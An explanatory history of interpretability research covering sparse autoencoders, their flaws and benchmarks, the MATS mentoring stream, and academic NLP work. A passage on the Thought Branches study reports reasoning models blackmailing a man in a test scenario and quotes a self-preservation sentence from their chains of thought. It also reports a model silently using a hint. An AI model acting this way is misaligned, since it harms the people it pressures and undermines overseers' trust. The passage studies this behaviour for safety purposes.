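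The penalty both determines which latents are active and lowers their values. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, separated these two effects in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, published in April. A *gated* autoencoder uses one set of calculations, the gate, to determine whether each latent is on, and another to set its strength. The penalty applies only to the gate. In the example, the gate's own value may still shrink to 1.95, but the latent turns on because that is above zero, and the second calculation can still give the correct value of 2. The two sets of calculations share most of their weights to save memory. On models of up to seven billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the original design for an equally accurate reconstruction.

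OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) dropped the penalty altogether. Its *TopK* autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, an idea that other researchers had used on images a decade earlier. In the example, an encoder with no constants gave the three latents values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 for the activation (1.2, 1.6), and the decoder returned twice what it should. With *k* set to 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third latent, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals the original activation. There is no shrinkage because nothing in the loss rewards smaller values. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting α and checking how many were active.

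A drawback of TopK is that it gives every input the same number of latents, although a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term in a legal argument. The activation (1, 1) is not a multiple of any of the three directions, so one latent cannot rebuild it. With *k* at 1, the decoder returns (0.84, 1.12). Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda addressed this limitation in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). During training, their design pools the latent values from a batch of inputs and keeps the largest. The average number of active latents stays fixed, but complicated inputs can have more than simple ones. When the autoencoder later handles one input at a time, it uses a fixed cut-off estimated from training. On GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter model from Google, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK did.

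The *JumpReLU* autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in July 2024, learns a separate cut-off for each latent. A value above the cut-off passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. Suppose the cut-off is 1.7 for all three latents in the example. For (1.2, 1.6), only the third latent passes, at its full value of 2. For (1.8, 0), a strong sign of French text alone, the values are 1.8, 0 and 1.08, so only the first latent passes, and the reconstruction is again exact. An ordinary encoder could apply the same cut-off by setting its constants to −1.7, but it would then subtract 1.7 from each value that passed, leaving 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

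JumpReLU also penalises the number of active latents, the quantity researchers had wanted to reduce. Because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, DeepMind's team treated the jump at each cut-off as a steep ramp when computing slopes. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat the gated and TopK designs on reconstruction at a given sparsity, and human raters found its latents about as easy to interpret as those of the other two.

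All these designs change how the autoencoder chooses active latents and sets their values. A Google DeepMind experiment reported in April 2024 raised doubts about whether the contest was measuring the right thing. To measure the quality of the dictionary by itself, the team discarded the encoders of trained autoencoders and used a slower search to compute the best sparse combination for each activation. They found that pushing for sparsity during training had made the dictionary's directions worse. Dictionaries from autoencoders trained with many active latents were better than those from sparser ones, even when the search could use only a few latents at a time.

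### Scaling to commercial models

Meanwhile, two companies tried the method on models that the public was using. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. The largest was some 8,000 times the size of the dictionary that the paper on the one-layer model had focused on eight months earlier. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

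Many of the latents were far more abstract than "Arabic script". One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in several other languages and in photographs, though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Others responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. The team warned against reading too much into these, for much the same reason that the toy-model paper had given.

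The dictionaries were also very incomplete, which was a serious problem for the plan to list every feature. In the largest, about 65% of the latents were dead. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and they thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

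Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published similar work two weeks later. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. Without special measures, up to 90% of the latents in their large autoencoders could die, but they reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a term to the loss. However, when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had failed to capture much of what distinguished GPT-4 from a weaker model.

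Mudide, Engels and colleagues found a way to build large dictionaries with less computing. Mudide, the first author, was a MATS alumnus and a newcomer to the field. They split the autoencoder into several smaller "experts" and sent each activation to just one of them. For a given amount of computing, these *Switch* autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than a single large one, although different experts sometimes learned the same feature, which wasted space.

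Most academics and students relied on autoencoders that others had trained. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released autoencoders for each layer of GPT-2 Small, and that autumn a Chinese team published *Llama Scope*, with 256 autoencoders for an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta.

The most influential release was *Gemma Scope*, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in the summer of 2024. It contains more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. They cover every layer of the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google had released, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 petabytes of activations. Students could now download the autoencoders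 and start experimenting without training their own. They could also look up individual latents without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research.

Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, came out in December 2025, after DeepMind's team had moved much of its own effort to other methods. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including versions trained for conversation. It also includes *transcoders*, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that use sparse latents to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoders are more useful for tracing circuits because they approximate a step of the computation, whereas sparse autoencoders describe the contents of a layer.

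### Latents with holes in them

Newcomers were better placed to find faults in the method than to scale it up. The most important fault to emerge was *feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A Is for Absorption* (September 2024). They looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" responded to such words except for a few, such as "short". Another latent, specific to the word "short", encoded the information about its first letter instead.

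The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). Two latents can rebuild this exactly, each with a value of 1, for a penalised sum of 2. A single latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) can also rebuild it, with a value of 1.41. Training favours the single latent because its sum is smaller, and the "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "short". Counting active latents instead of summing their values gives the same result, because one is fewer than two. The improved encoders of 2024 therefore did nothing to prevent absorption.

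The earlier example of the French contract, where one latent replaced two, involved features that often occur apart. Absorption is harder to avoid because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so no input pushes training toward a separate direction for the specific feature.

Absorption is also easy to miss. A researcher who reads the passages that activate the latent sees only words starting with S and labels it accordingly. Those passages don't show the S words on which it failed to activate. If a latent labelled "deception" had similar gaps, someone using it to monitor a model could miss the kinds of deception that had latents of their own.

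To measure absorption, Chanin's group trained a linear probe for each letter to check independently whether the model's activations contained the information. They then found the latents that best tracked the letter and collected the words where the probe was right but those latents did not activate. They counted a word as a case of absorption if another latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and supplied the missing information. They found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

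Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed the *Matryoshka* autoencoder to counter the problem. It is named after Russian dolls because its dictionaries are nested inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 2,000 latents, the next of the first 8,000, and so on, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the example has a single latent, for "starts with S", and no room for one for "short". If that latent stays off for "short", the squared error is 2, and if it turns on, the error is 1. Training therefore keeps it on, and the larger dictionary only needs to add the missing (0, 1). General features tend to settle in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the larger. The design greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

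Matryoshka autoencoders have a weakness of their own, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named *feature hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features and some features tend to occur together, it mixes parts of one feature into the latent for another, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. The mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, and the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow by design. The sparsity term in the loss causes absorption and the reconstruction term causes hedging, so adjusting the balance between the two terms cannot remove both faults.

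### Whether better reconstruction meant better latents

Researchers argued for nearly every 2024 design with the same chart, which plots reconstruction accuracy against the number of active latents. They considered a design better if its curve lay above the others. They relied on this chart because it was easy to produce and required no knowledge of the true features, but several groups, many of them made up of newcomers to the field, began to look for tests that more directly measured what they cared about.

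Board games offered a way to test sparse autoencoders against known answers. A small language model trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games has to keep track of the board, and researchers know what is on every square. Huben tried this on an Othello model in March 2024 and found latents for only 9 of 180 facts about the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues turned the idea into a standard measure. For each fact, such as a knight standing on a particular square, they looked for the latent that matched it best. They also checked how much of the board they could reconstruct from the active latents.

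Language had no such answer key, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues used tasks with a known right outcome. In one, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data chosen so that all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it learned to rely partly on gender. They then removed the latents related to gender and measured how much the classifier improved on balanced data. In the other task, they removed the latents for one category, such as a single profession, and checked whether a probe for that category got worse while the probes for other categories did not. Both kinds of removal work well only if the dictionary keeps different concepts in different latents.

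Karvonen and Rager then led *SAEBench* (2025), a larger project with more than ten collaborators. It combined these two tasks with six others: measuring absorption, automatically scoring explanations, charting reconstruction in the usual way, finding a concept with only a handful of latents, changing one fact about a city or person without changing others, and removing a model's knowledge of a subject. The team applied all eight to more than 200 autoencoders of different designs, trained on the same data to make the comparison fair.

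Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly less well at a given sparsity, which had been the main basis for comparing designs, but they scored much higher on measures of how well they separated concepts, and this lead grew with dictionary size. No single level of sparsity was best for every task. SAEBench compared autoencoders mostly with one another, so it left open whether the best of them beat simpler methods such as probes and prompting.

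Conjecture had proposed agreement between dictionaries as a sign of success, but this test also gave poor results. Cunningham and Riggs had already found that agreement weakened as dictionaries grew. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had close matches in larger ones, but most of those in a dictionary of 2,048 had none. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on an eight-billion-parameter model, only about 30% of the features appeared in every run.

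*SynthSAEBench*, from 2026, returned to artificial data with known features, on a larger and more realistic scale. Among other designs, it tested the matching-pursuit autoencoder, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. This more powerful encoder improved reconstruction by exploiting the noise that overlapping features create, without learning the true features.

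## One training stream: from no experience to a conference paper

Several of the newcomers who worked on sparse autoencoders, including Hoagy Cunningham, came through MATS. Each MATS mentor leads a "stream", a small group with its own subject. Neel Nanda, who by 2025 headed Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, leads the best-documented stream and has published its timetable, admission standards and results. Many of the stream's members were new to the field.

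### How the stream works

Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send Nanda a write-up of what they learned. They can use AI tools, and time spent studying beforehand doesn't count toward the limit.

About 32 of them go on to a paid five-week online trial. For the first three weeks they study part time and try projects lasting a few days each. In the last two weeks they work full time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then picks about eight people, based largely on the sprint projects.

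Those eight spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some questions online. Many scholars then stay for an extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

The process therefore takes a good deal longer than 12 weeks. For the cohort that began its research in January 2026, seven months passed between the application deadline and the end of the research phase. The next round had the same number of places and took eight months, according to the timetable in Ha (2025), *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

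By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Top conferences had accepted 15 papers. Seven alumni did interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026 the MATS page *Neel Nanda* gave the number of scholars as about 60. Scholars in the stream wrote the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's well-known work on them. Another paper from the stream, on how models refuse requests, led to follow-up projects at several AI companies.

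"No experience" here means no experience in interpretability. Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 scholars from four recent cohorts. Thirteen had postgraduate training in machine learning: nine doctoral students or recent graduates, three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. Seven were undergraduates and five had been software engineers. The other eight included two financial traders, a physicist and a neuroscientist. Most were early in their careers, so the stream provides more evidence about training new researchers than about redirecting established ones.

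### Two papers on reasoning models

In the summer 2025 cohort, five of the eight scholars had done little or no interpretability research before. Applications were due on 28 February, and Nanda's call for applicants listed reasoning models first among promising subjects. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most interpretability methods examine how a model computes a single token, but a chain of thought can contain thousands of tokens, and each can affect the ones after it.

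Two of the scholars, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, took up this subject. Bogdan was new to interpretability but experienced in research and statistics. He was a postdoctoral researcher in psychology and neuroscience who had analysed 20 years of psychology papers to see which kinds of findings replicate.

Their first paper, *Thought Anchors* (2025), written with Nanda and Arthur Conmy, looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that most affect the final answer. The main method is resampling. To test the thirteenth sentence, for example, the researchers keep the first twelve and have the model write a new thirteenth sentence and continue to an answer. They repeat this many times and exclude runs where the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one. If the answers in the remaining runs differ a lot from the original ones, the sentence was important.

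One model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. Counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit gives 20. Between the sixth and twelfth sentences of its reasoning, the model moved towards 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell. In the thirteenth it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. Earlier researchers had measured progress by interrupting a model and making it answer at once, a method that misses this turning point.

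Across many maths problems, the most influential sentences were usually those where the model planned or reconsidered its work. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had less influence. Bogdan and Macar also looked inside the model and found attention heads that repeatedly attended to a few earlier sentences, often the influential ones. They called the work preliminary. The attention results depend partly on a sentence's position in the text, and the paper did not deal properly with models that correct their own errors.

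Error correction matters because a model may lose a sentence and then write the same thing two lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, took on this problem. They resampled repeatedly until an idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain, and called the number of attempts the idea's *resilience*. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

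importance = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here q(a) is the probability of outcome a when the sentence is present, p(a) is its probability when the idea is absent, and the sum covers all outcomes. The result is zero if removing the idea doesn't change these probabilities.

They applied this to a scenario in which models had threatened to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two outcomes, a fall in the rate of blackmail from 50% to 47% would give 0.0018. Sentences that planned the threat were more important.

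Macar and colleagues concluded that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, and that self-preservation may not drive the blackmail. The first conclusion is better supported. Resampling changes the text but not the model's weights, so a tendency towards self-protection could shape the plan without appearing in words. Still, the experiment gives safety researchers a good reason not to assume that a model's stated motive caused its behaviour.

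The same paper reports that inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into chains of thought barely changed how often models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. The models tended to ignore or overwrite text they would not have written, which is a practical problem for researchers who edit chains of thought.

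A third experiment concerned hints that a model uses but never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They then copied parts of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the note. As they copied more sentences, the model gave that wrong answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions, such as whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

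Bogdan and Macar worked quickly, labelling data in April and May and posting their first paper in June and their second in October. MATS's *Summer 2025* dates the research phase from June to August, so they must have done much of the work on the first paper before that phase or just as it began. The second paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, a little over a year after they could first have applied to the stream. They also submitted the first to ICLR, but ML Anthology's *Macar, Uzay*, a page in an index of machine learning papers, lists only the second. Other researchers have since built on the first paper to find sentences at which a model commits to agreeing with its user, and being useful in this way is a stricter standard than conference acceptance.

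The choice of subject made this speed easier. Resampling uses only the model's text, so a newcomer needs little of the field's specialised knowledge to do it. For the same reason, it is not mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense. The subject was also new enough to have few experts. But in slides for the conference, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) warned that this "interpretability window may close soon".

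Others in the cohort studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists at least five ICLR 2026 papers that Nanda co-wrote, including one on this subject.

### How much the training explains

The record shows that some newcomers can publish good work within a year, but the stream admits too few of them to show how many could. Nanda's application task deters anyone unwilling to give up a weekend or more with no promise of a place. Admission to the trial is competitive, and only about a quarter of the people in it reach the research phase. By then, each scholar has completed the application task, several small projects and a two-week sprint, and has done better than most of the others in the trial.

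The people who narrowly miss the last cut would make a reasonable comparison with similar people who get the full training, though MATS has not followed a group of rejected applicants. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people who missed that cut write papers from their sprint projects, and five found other MATS mentors. If about 24 people missed it, at least a third of them still wrote a paper. That suggests people can write a first paper without the final 12 weeks, though these people had been through the trial and had some of Nanda's help.

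The scholars also had help. Nanda supplies a long list of problems and sees the supervisor's main job as lending scholars "research taste", the judgement to choose a good problem, design a convincing experiment and abandon a dead end. For *Thought Anchors*, Nanda suggested the general subject before the scholars applied, and the paper credits Conmy with proposing the resampling method. Bogdan and Macar did the research, engineering and writing.

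Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's, later became a mentor too. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to carry one out quickly. This division of labour makes sense because the programme selects people who can already work fast, and the mentor provides the judgement that takes longest to learn.

Nanda's advice to people learning alone is consistent with this. A learner who keeps to the timetable in Nanda's beginners' guide should be ready for more serious work after six to eight weeks. The guide gives no such timetable for research taste, which develops slowly because a researcher may need months to find out whether an idea was good. Nanda tells beginners to put taste aside at first and borrow ideas from a mentor or an earlier paper. A first conference paper written under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the people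 who wrote it could run a project on their own.

Better tools have also helped. In September 2025 Nanda wrote that recent scholars had been strikingly better than those of six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models, which help with coding. A 2025 cohort may have been faster than a 2023 cohort even if the people and the teaching were no better.

Nearly all the figures come from Nanda or MATS, often in advertisements for the programme. The August 2025 call described the publication record in three ways: the "typical" scholar published a paper at a top conference as joint first author, "almost all" recent scholars had done so, and all of them had. It also noted that many of the papers were still awaiting review. The papers are public, so anyone can check them. Admissions are harder to check. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part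 of an unsigned study of how MATS selected its summer 2026 fellows, leaves out Nanda's stream because that stream has its own selection process.

### Results across MATS

In 2025, MATS as a whole counted more than 450 researchers and 115 papers, about one paper for every four people. Nanda's stream had more than 30 papers for 50 people, and since scholars usually write in pairs, that is more than one paper per pair. The comparison is rough because MATS also covers policy, theory and other subjects in which people publish less at machine learning conferences.

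After the winter 2023–24 round, MATS published a review of its 63 scholars. Mentors assessed 56 of them and predicted what they could do if they wanted to. They thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and nine could found a research organisation.

A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gives some idea of what happened. The figures below come from an unsigned analysis of it by MATS and combine each round's main cohort with its extension.

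| MATS round | People who answered | Any publication after MATS | Top conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| Winter 2025 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 |

Only ten people from the winter 2023–24 round answered, and seven of them reported a top conference paper, close to what the mentors had predicted. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, which would raise the figures, but the analysis also counted missing answers as "no", which lowers them. The low numbers for summer 2025 mean little because those scholars had only just finished. The summer 2024 round had at least nine months longer, and fewer than half of its respondents had a top conference paper. Nanda's stream seems to do considerably better than that, though its stricter selection and choice of subjects could explain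 much of the gap.

In the survey, 32 alumni said they had gained research or technical skill from MATS, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of the programme's effect on careers therefore comes from helping people get noticed. Many were also already entering the field. In the winter 2023–24 round, 37% of scholars said they would most likely have spent the winter on AI alignment research even without MATS, though most of them would have had no mentor.

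Of the talks that MATS scholars gave at the end of that round, 52% were about interpretability and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability specifically. MATS decided that mechanistic work was over-represented and planned to support more research on testing models for dangerous abilities, supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and "control", which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it worked against its developers. By the winter 2025 round, MATS had reduced interpretability's share.

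MATS had no complaint about the quality of the interpretability scholars. It saw its mentors as a set of bets on different approaches, some of which would fail. It was also large enough to affect the balance of the whole field, taking about 60 scholars a round when it estimated that about 500 people worked on technical AI safety. Interpretability was attracting people easily, so an extra place could do more good in a neglected area. This matters in judging the influx, because a programme can train people quickly and still send too many of them into the same subject.

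### The supply of mentors

Supervising a paper takes little of a mentor's time. Nanda spends 18 hours in meetings with one pair over 12 weeks. If both scholars work 40 hours a week, that comes to 960 hours of their time, more than 50 for each hour of meetings. They work fewer hours per hour of total supervision, since Nanda also reads drafts and answers messages, and other senior researchers help.

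Even so, one person can supervise only a few pairs. Nanda took ten scholars into the research phase in winter 2023–24 and planned to take about eight in summer 2026, so the stream has not grown with the field. Conmy offers to interview people from the research sprint whom Nanda has no room for.

MATS described mentors' time as its main constraint in the 2023–24 review. Of the mentors it surveyed, 95% said that another scholar would have taken time from their own projects. Far fewer than expected found that mentoring advanced their own research, and MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for too much from a ten-week programme. Training newcomers therefore takes time from experienced researchers' own work, and a count of the newcomers' papers leaves this out.

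Money was also short. MATS had cut the recommended stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which let it take about 18 more scholars, but it still could not fund every scholar its mentors wanted. Later, many people were willing to mentor. For winter 2025, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars. For summer 2025, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and ran the round with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. Either many of the prospective mentors did not meet its standards, or it lacked the money and space for more fellows.

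MATS has since expanded, moving to three rounds a year in 2026. By August of that year it had trained more than 630 researchers. Even so, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer round.

Former scholars can later become mentors. Joseph Bloom was in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24 and then supervised the work on feature absorption, published in September 2024, at another training programme. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* now lists Bloom as head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. But Bloom had been a maintainer of TransformerLens before joining the stream, and someone who starts with no experience will probably need longer to become a mentor.

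## Academic language researchers join the field

Academics in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, so they already had most of the interpretability skills that the scholars in Nanda's stream had to learn before contributing. Of all the entrants, they come closest to trained researchers changing direction, though some continued much the same work under a new name.

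### Two communities with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the story from the academics' side. The older community, which they call NLP interpretability, began by studying how pre-transformer networks represent grammar. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track in the main conference. Barez and colleagues mention a much earlier example of such work, a 1991 paper in which Elman used principal component analysis to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

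Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from other interpretability work, which then mostly meant saliency maps. These highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and researchers were losing faith in them. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when his group and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.

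The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newer one shared most of its work on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics did not know this community was growing, and its members may have assumed that academics were absent from the forums because they were not interested. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without seeing the earlier papers.

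The friction began when the newer community started publishing at conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another academic, remarked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders of the newer work replied that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

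### What the newcomers repeated and what they added

Probing is one example of what annoyed the academics. They had been training probes since the mid-2010s to detect properties such as parts of speech and sentence length. By 2019 they had also learned that probes could be badly misleading. Some methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which meant the probe had itself learned the task and revealed little about the model.

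Academics came up with several safeguards against misreading probe results. One is to give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe gets 97% accuracy on real parts of speech and 95% on the arbitrary labels, most of its success probably comes from memorising words. Another safeguard is to remove the information the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

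The newer community took up linear probes and met the same objection, that a layer can contain information the model doesn't use. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the sparse autoencoder as a kind of probe that needs no labels, and think it has the same problem. They add that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse codes since at least 2018. Doing without labels is still an advance, because an ordinary probe can only find a property that someone has thought of and collected examples for, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidates that nobody chose in advance.

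The newcomers misattributed activation patching. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, but two groups of academics had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but classed ROME, which relies on it, as not mechanistic. The newer community mainly made patching faster and more scalable. Nanda and others worked out an approximation that estimates, all at once, the effect of patching each part of a model. Academics had also described individual attention heads that behave predictably, and Olsson and colleagues extended this in their work on induction heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

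### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 even specialists were asking what made a piece of research mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety.
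- **Broad cultural:** any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

A probe that an NLP laboratory trained in 2017 fits both broad meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" but neither narrow one. An identical probe that a MATS scholar trained in 2023 would also fit the narrow cultural meaning. Some researchers want a still stricter technical standard, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because the account of them doesn't explain how the model detects that a pattern is repeating.

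Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute academics' adoption of the label mostly to incentives. Students wanted supervisors in mechanistic interpretability, and charities worried about AI risk had given out millions of dollars in grants for it. They also mention the free pizza that student societies served at discussions of AI risk. Academics who used the term showed the newer community that they were taking part in its conversation. These incentives were real, but the account is an insider's, includes some jokes, and isn't based on a survey of the academics concerned.

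Judging by the conference counts, relabelling explained only a small part of the field's apparent growth, since papers with the older keyword "interpretability" were multiplying too. Even if half of the 100 main-track papers of 2025 came from people who would have done the same research under another name, the other 50 would still be nearly four times the total for 2023. But the 2023 total was too low, because it left out forum posts and earlier academic work that would now carry the label, so this kind of research grew more slowly than the counts imply.

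Researchers have since applied the label to older work as well. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe scattered communities converging on the term and count papers from as early as 1986 as part of the field's history. Saphra co-wrote the survey, as did Hassan Sajjad, who was studying neurons in translation models by 2019. Academics who only changed labels did not add to the amount of safety research, though those who took up a new method or problem may have. The clearest cases are papers that the two communities wrote together.

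### Finding a circuit made of latents

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known interpretability papers involving academic language researchers. It appeared about six months after the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models. Samuel Marks, joint first author with Aaron Mueller, had a grant for alignment research from Open Philanthropy. Can Rager worked independently with money from donors on Manifund. Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov were academics who had co-written a 2021 study of how language models match verbs to their subjects, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* adapted data from that study. Eric Michaud of MIT and David Bau of Northeastern were the other co-authors. Logan Riggs, who had co-written one of the first sparse autoencoder papers in September 2023, helped train the autoencoders.

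Marks and colleagues built circuits out of latents, which are easier to interpret than the attention heads or neurons that made up earlier circuits. They trained autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on three kinds of activation in each of Pythia-70M's six layers. They also kept what each autoencoder failed to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variation, as an "error" component, so that latents and errors add up to exactly what the model computes.

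To find out which latents matter, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The model's preference for a plural verb is

m = ln P("are") − ln P("is")

A latent's *indirect effect* is measured by activation patching. It is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the latent is set to the value it had for "The teachers". Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" 0.20, so m is −2.30. Replacing one latent's value changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.16, which raises m to −1.39. The latent's indirect effect is 0.92, calculated from the unrounded values of m.

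With more than half a million latents at each token, a separate run for each would take far too long. Calculus offers a shortcut:

effect ≈ slope × (new value − old value)

The slope is the rate at which m changes as the latent's value changes. A single backward pass through the network, the operation normally used in training, gives the slopes for all the latents. If a latent goes from 0 to 3 and its slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.9. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope varies. For example, a latent that has no effect until its value passes 1 has a slope of zero at 0, so its estimated effect would be zero. Marks and colleagues found that this simple version underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network, so they used slopes at ten points between the old and new values. They kept the latents with large effects, estimated the connections between them in a similar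 way, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

They then tested whether the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour by fixing everything outside it at its average value. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

If the whole model scores 3.5, the circuit alone scores 2.0, and the model with every component fixed at its average scores 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or one half. Fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

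That comparison favors the latents. Each error component counts as a single item, although it contains a great deal of information that nobody has interpreted, and removing the error components from the model's main stream of activations severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later argued the opposite case, that small circuits don't require latents.

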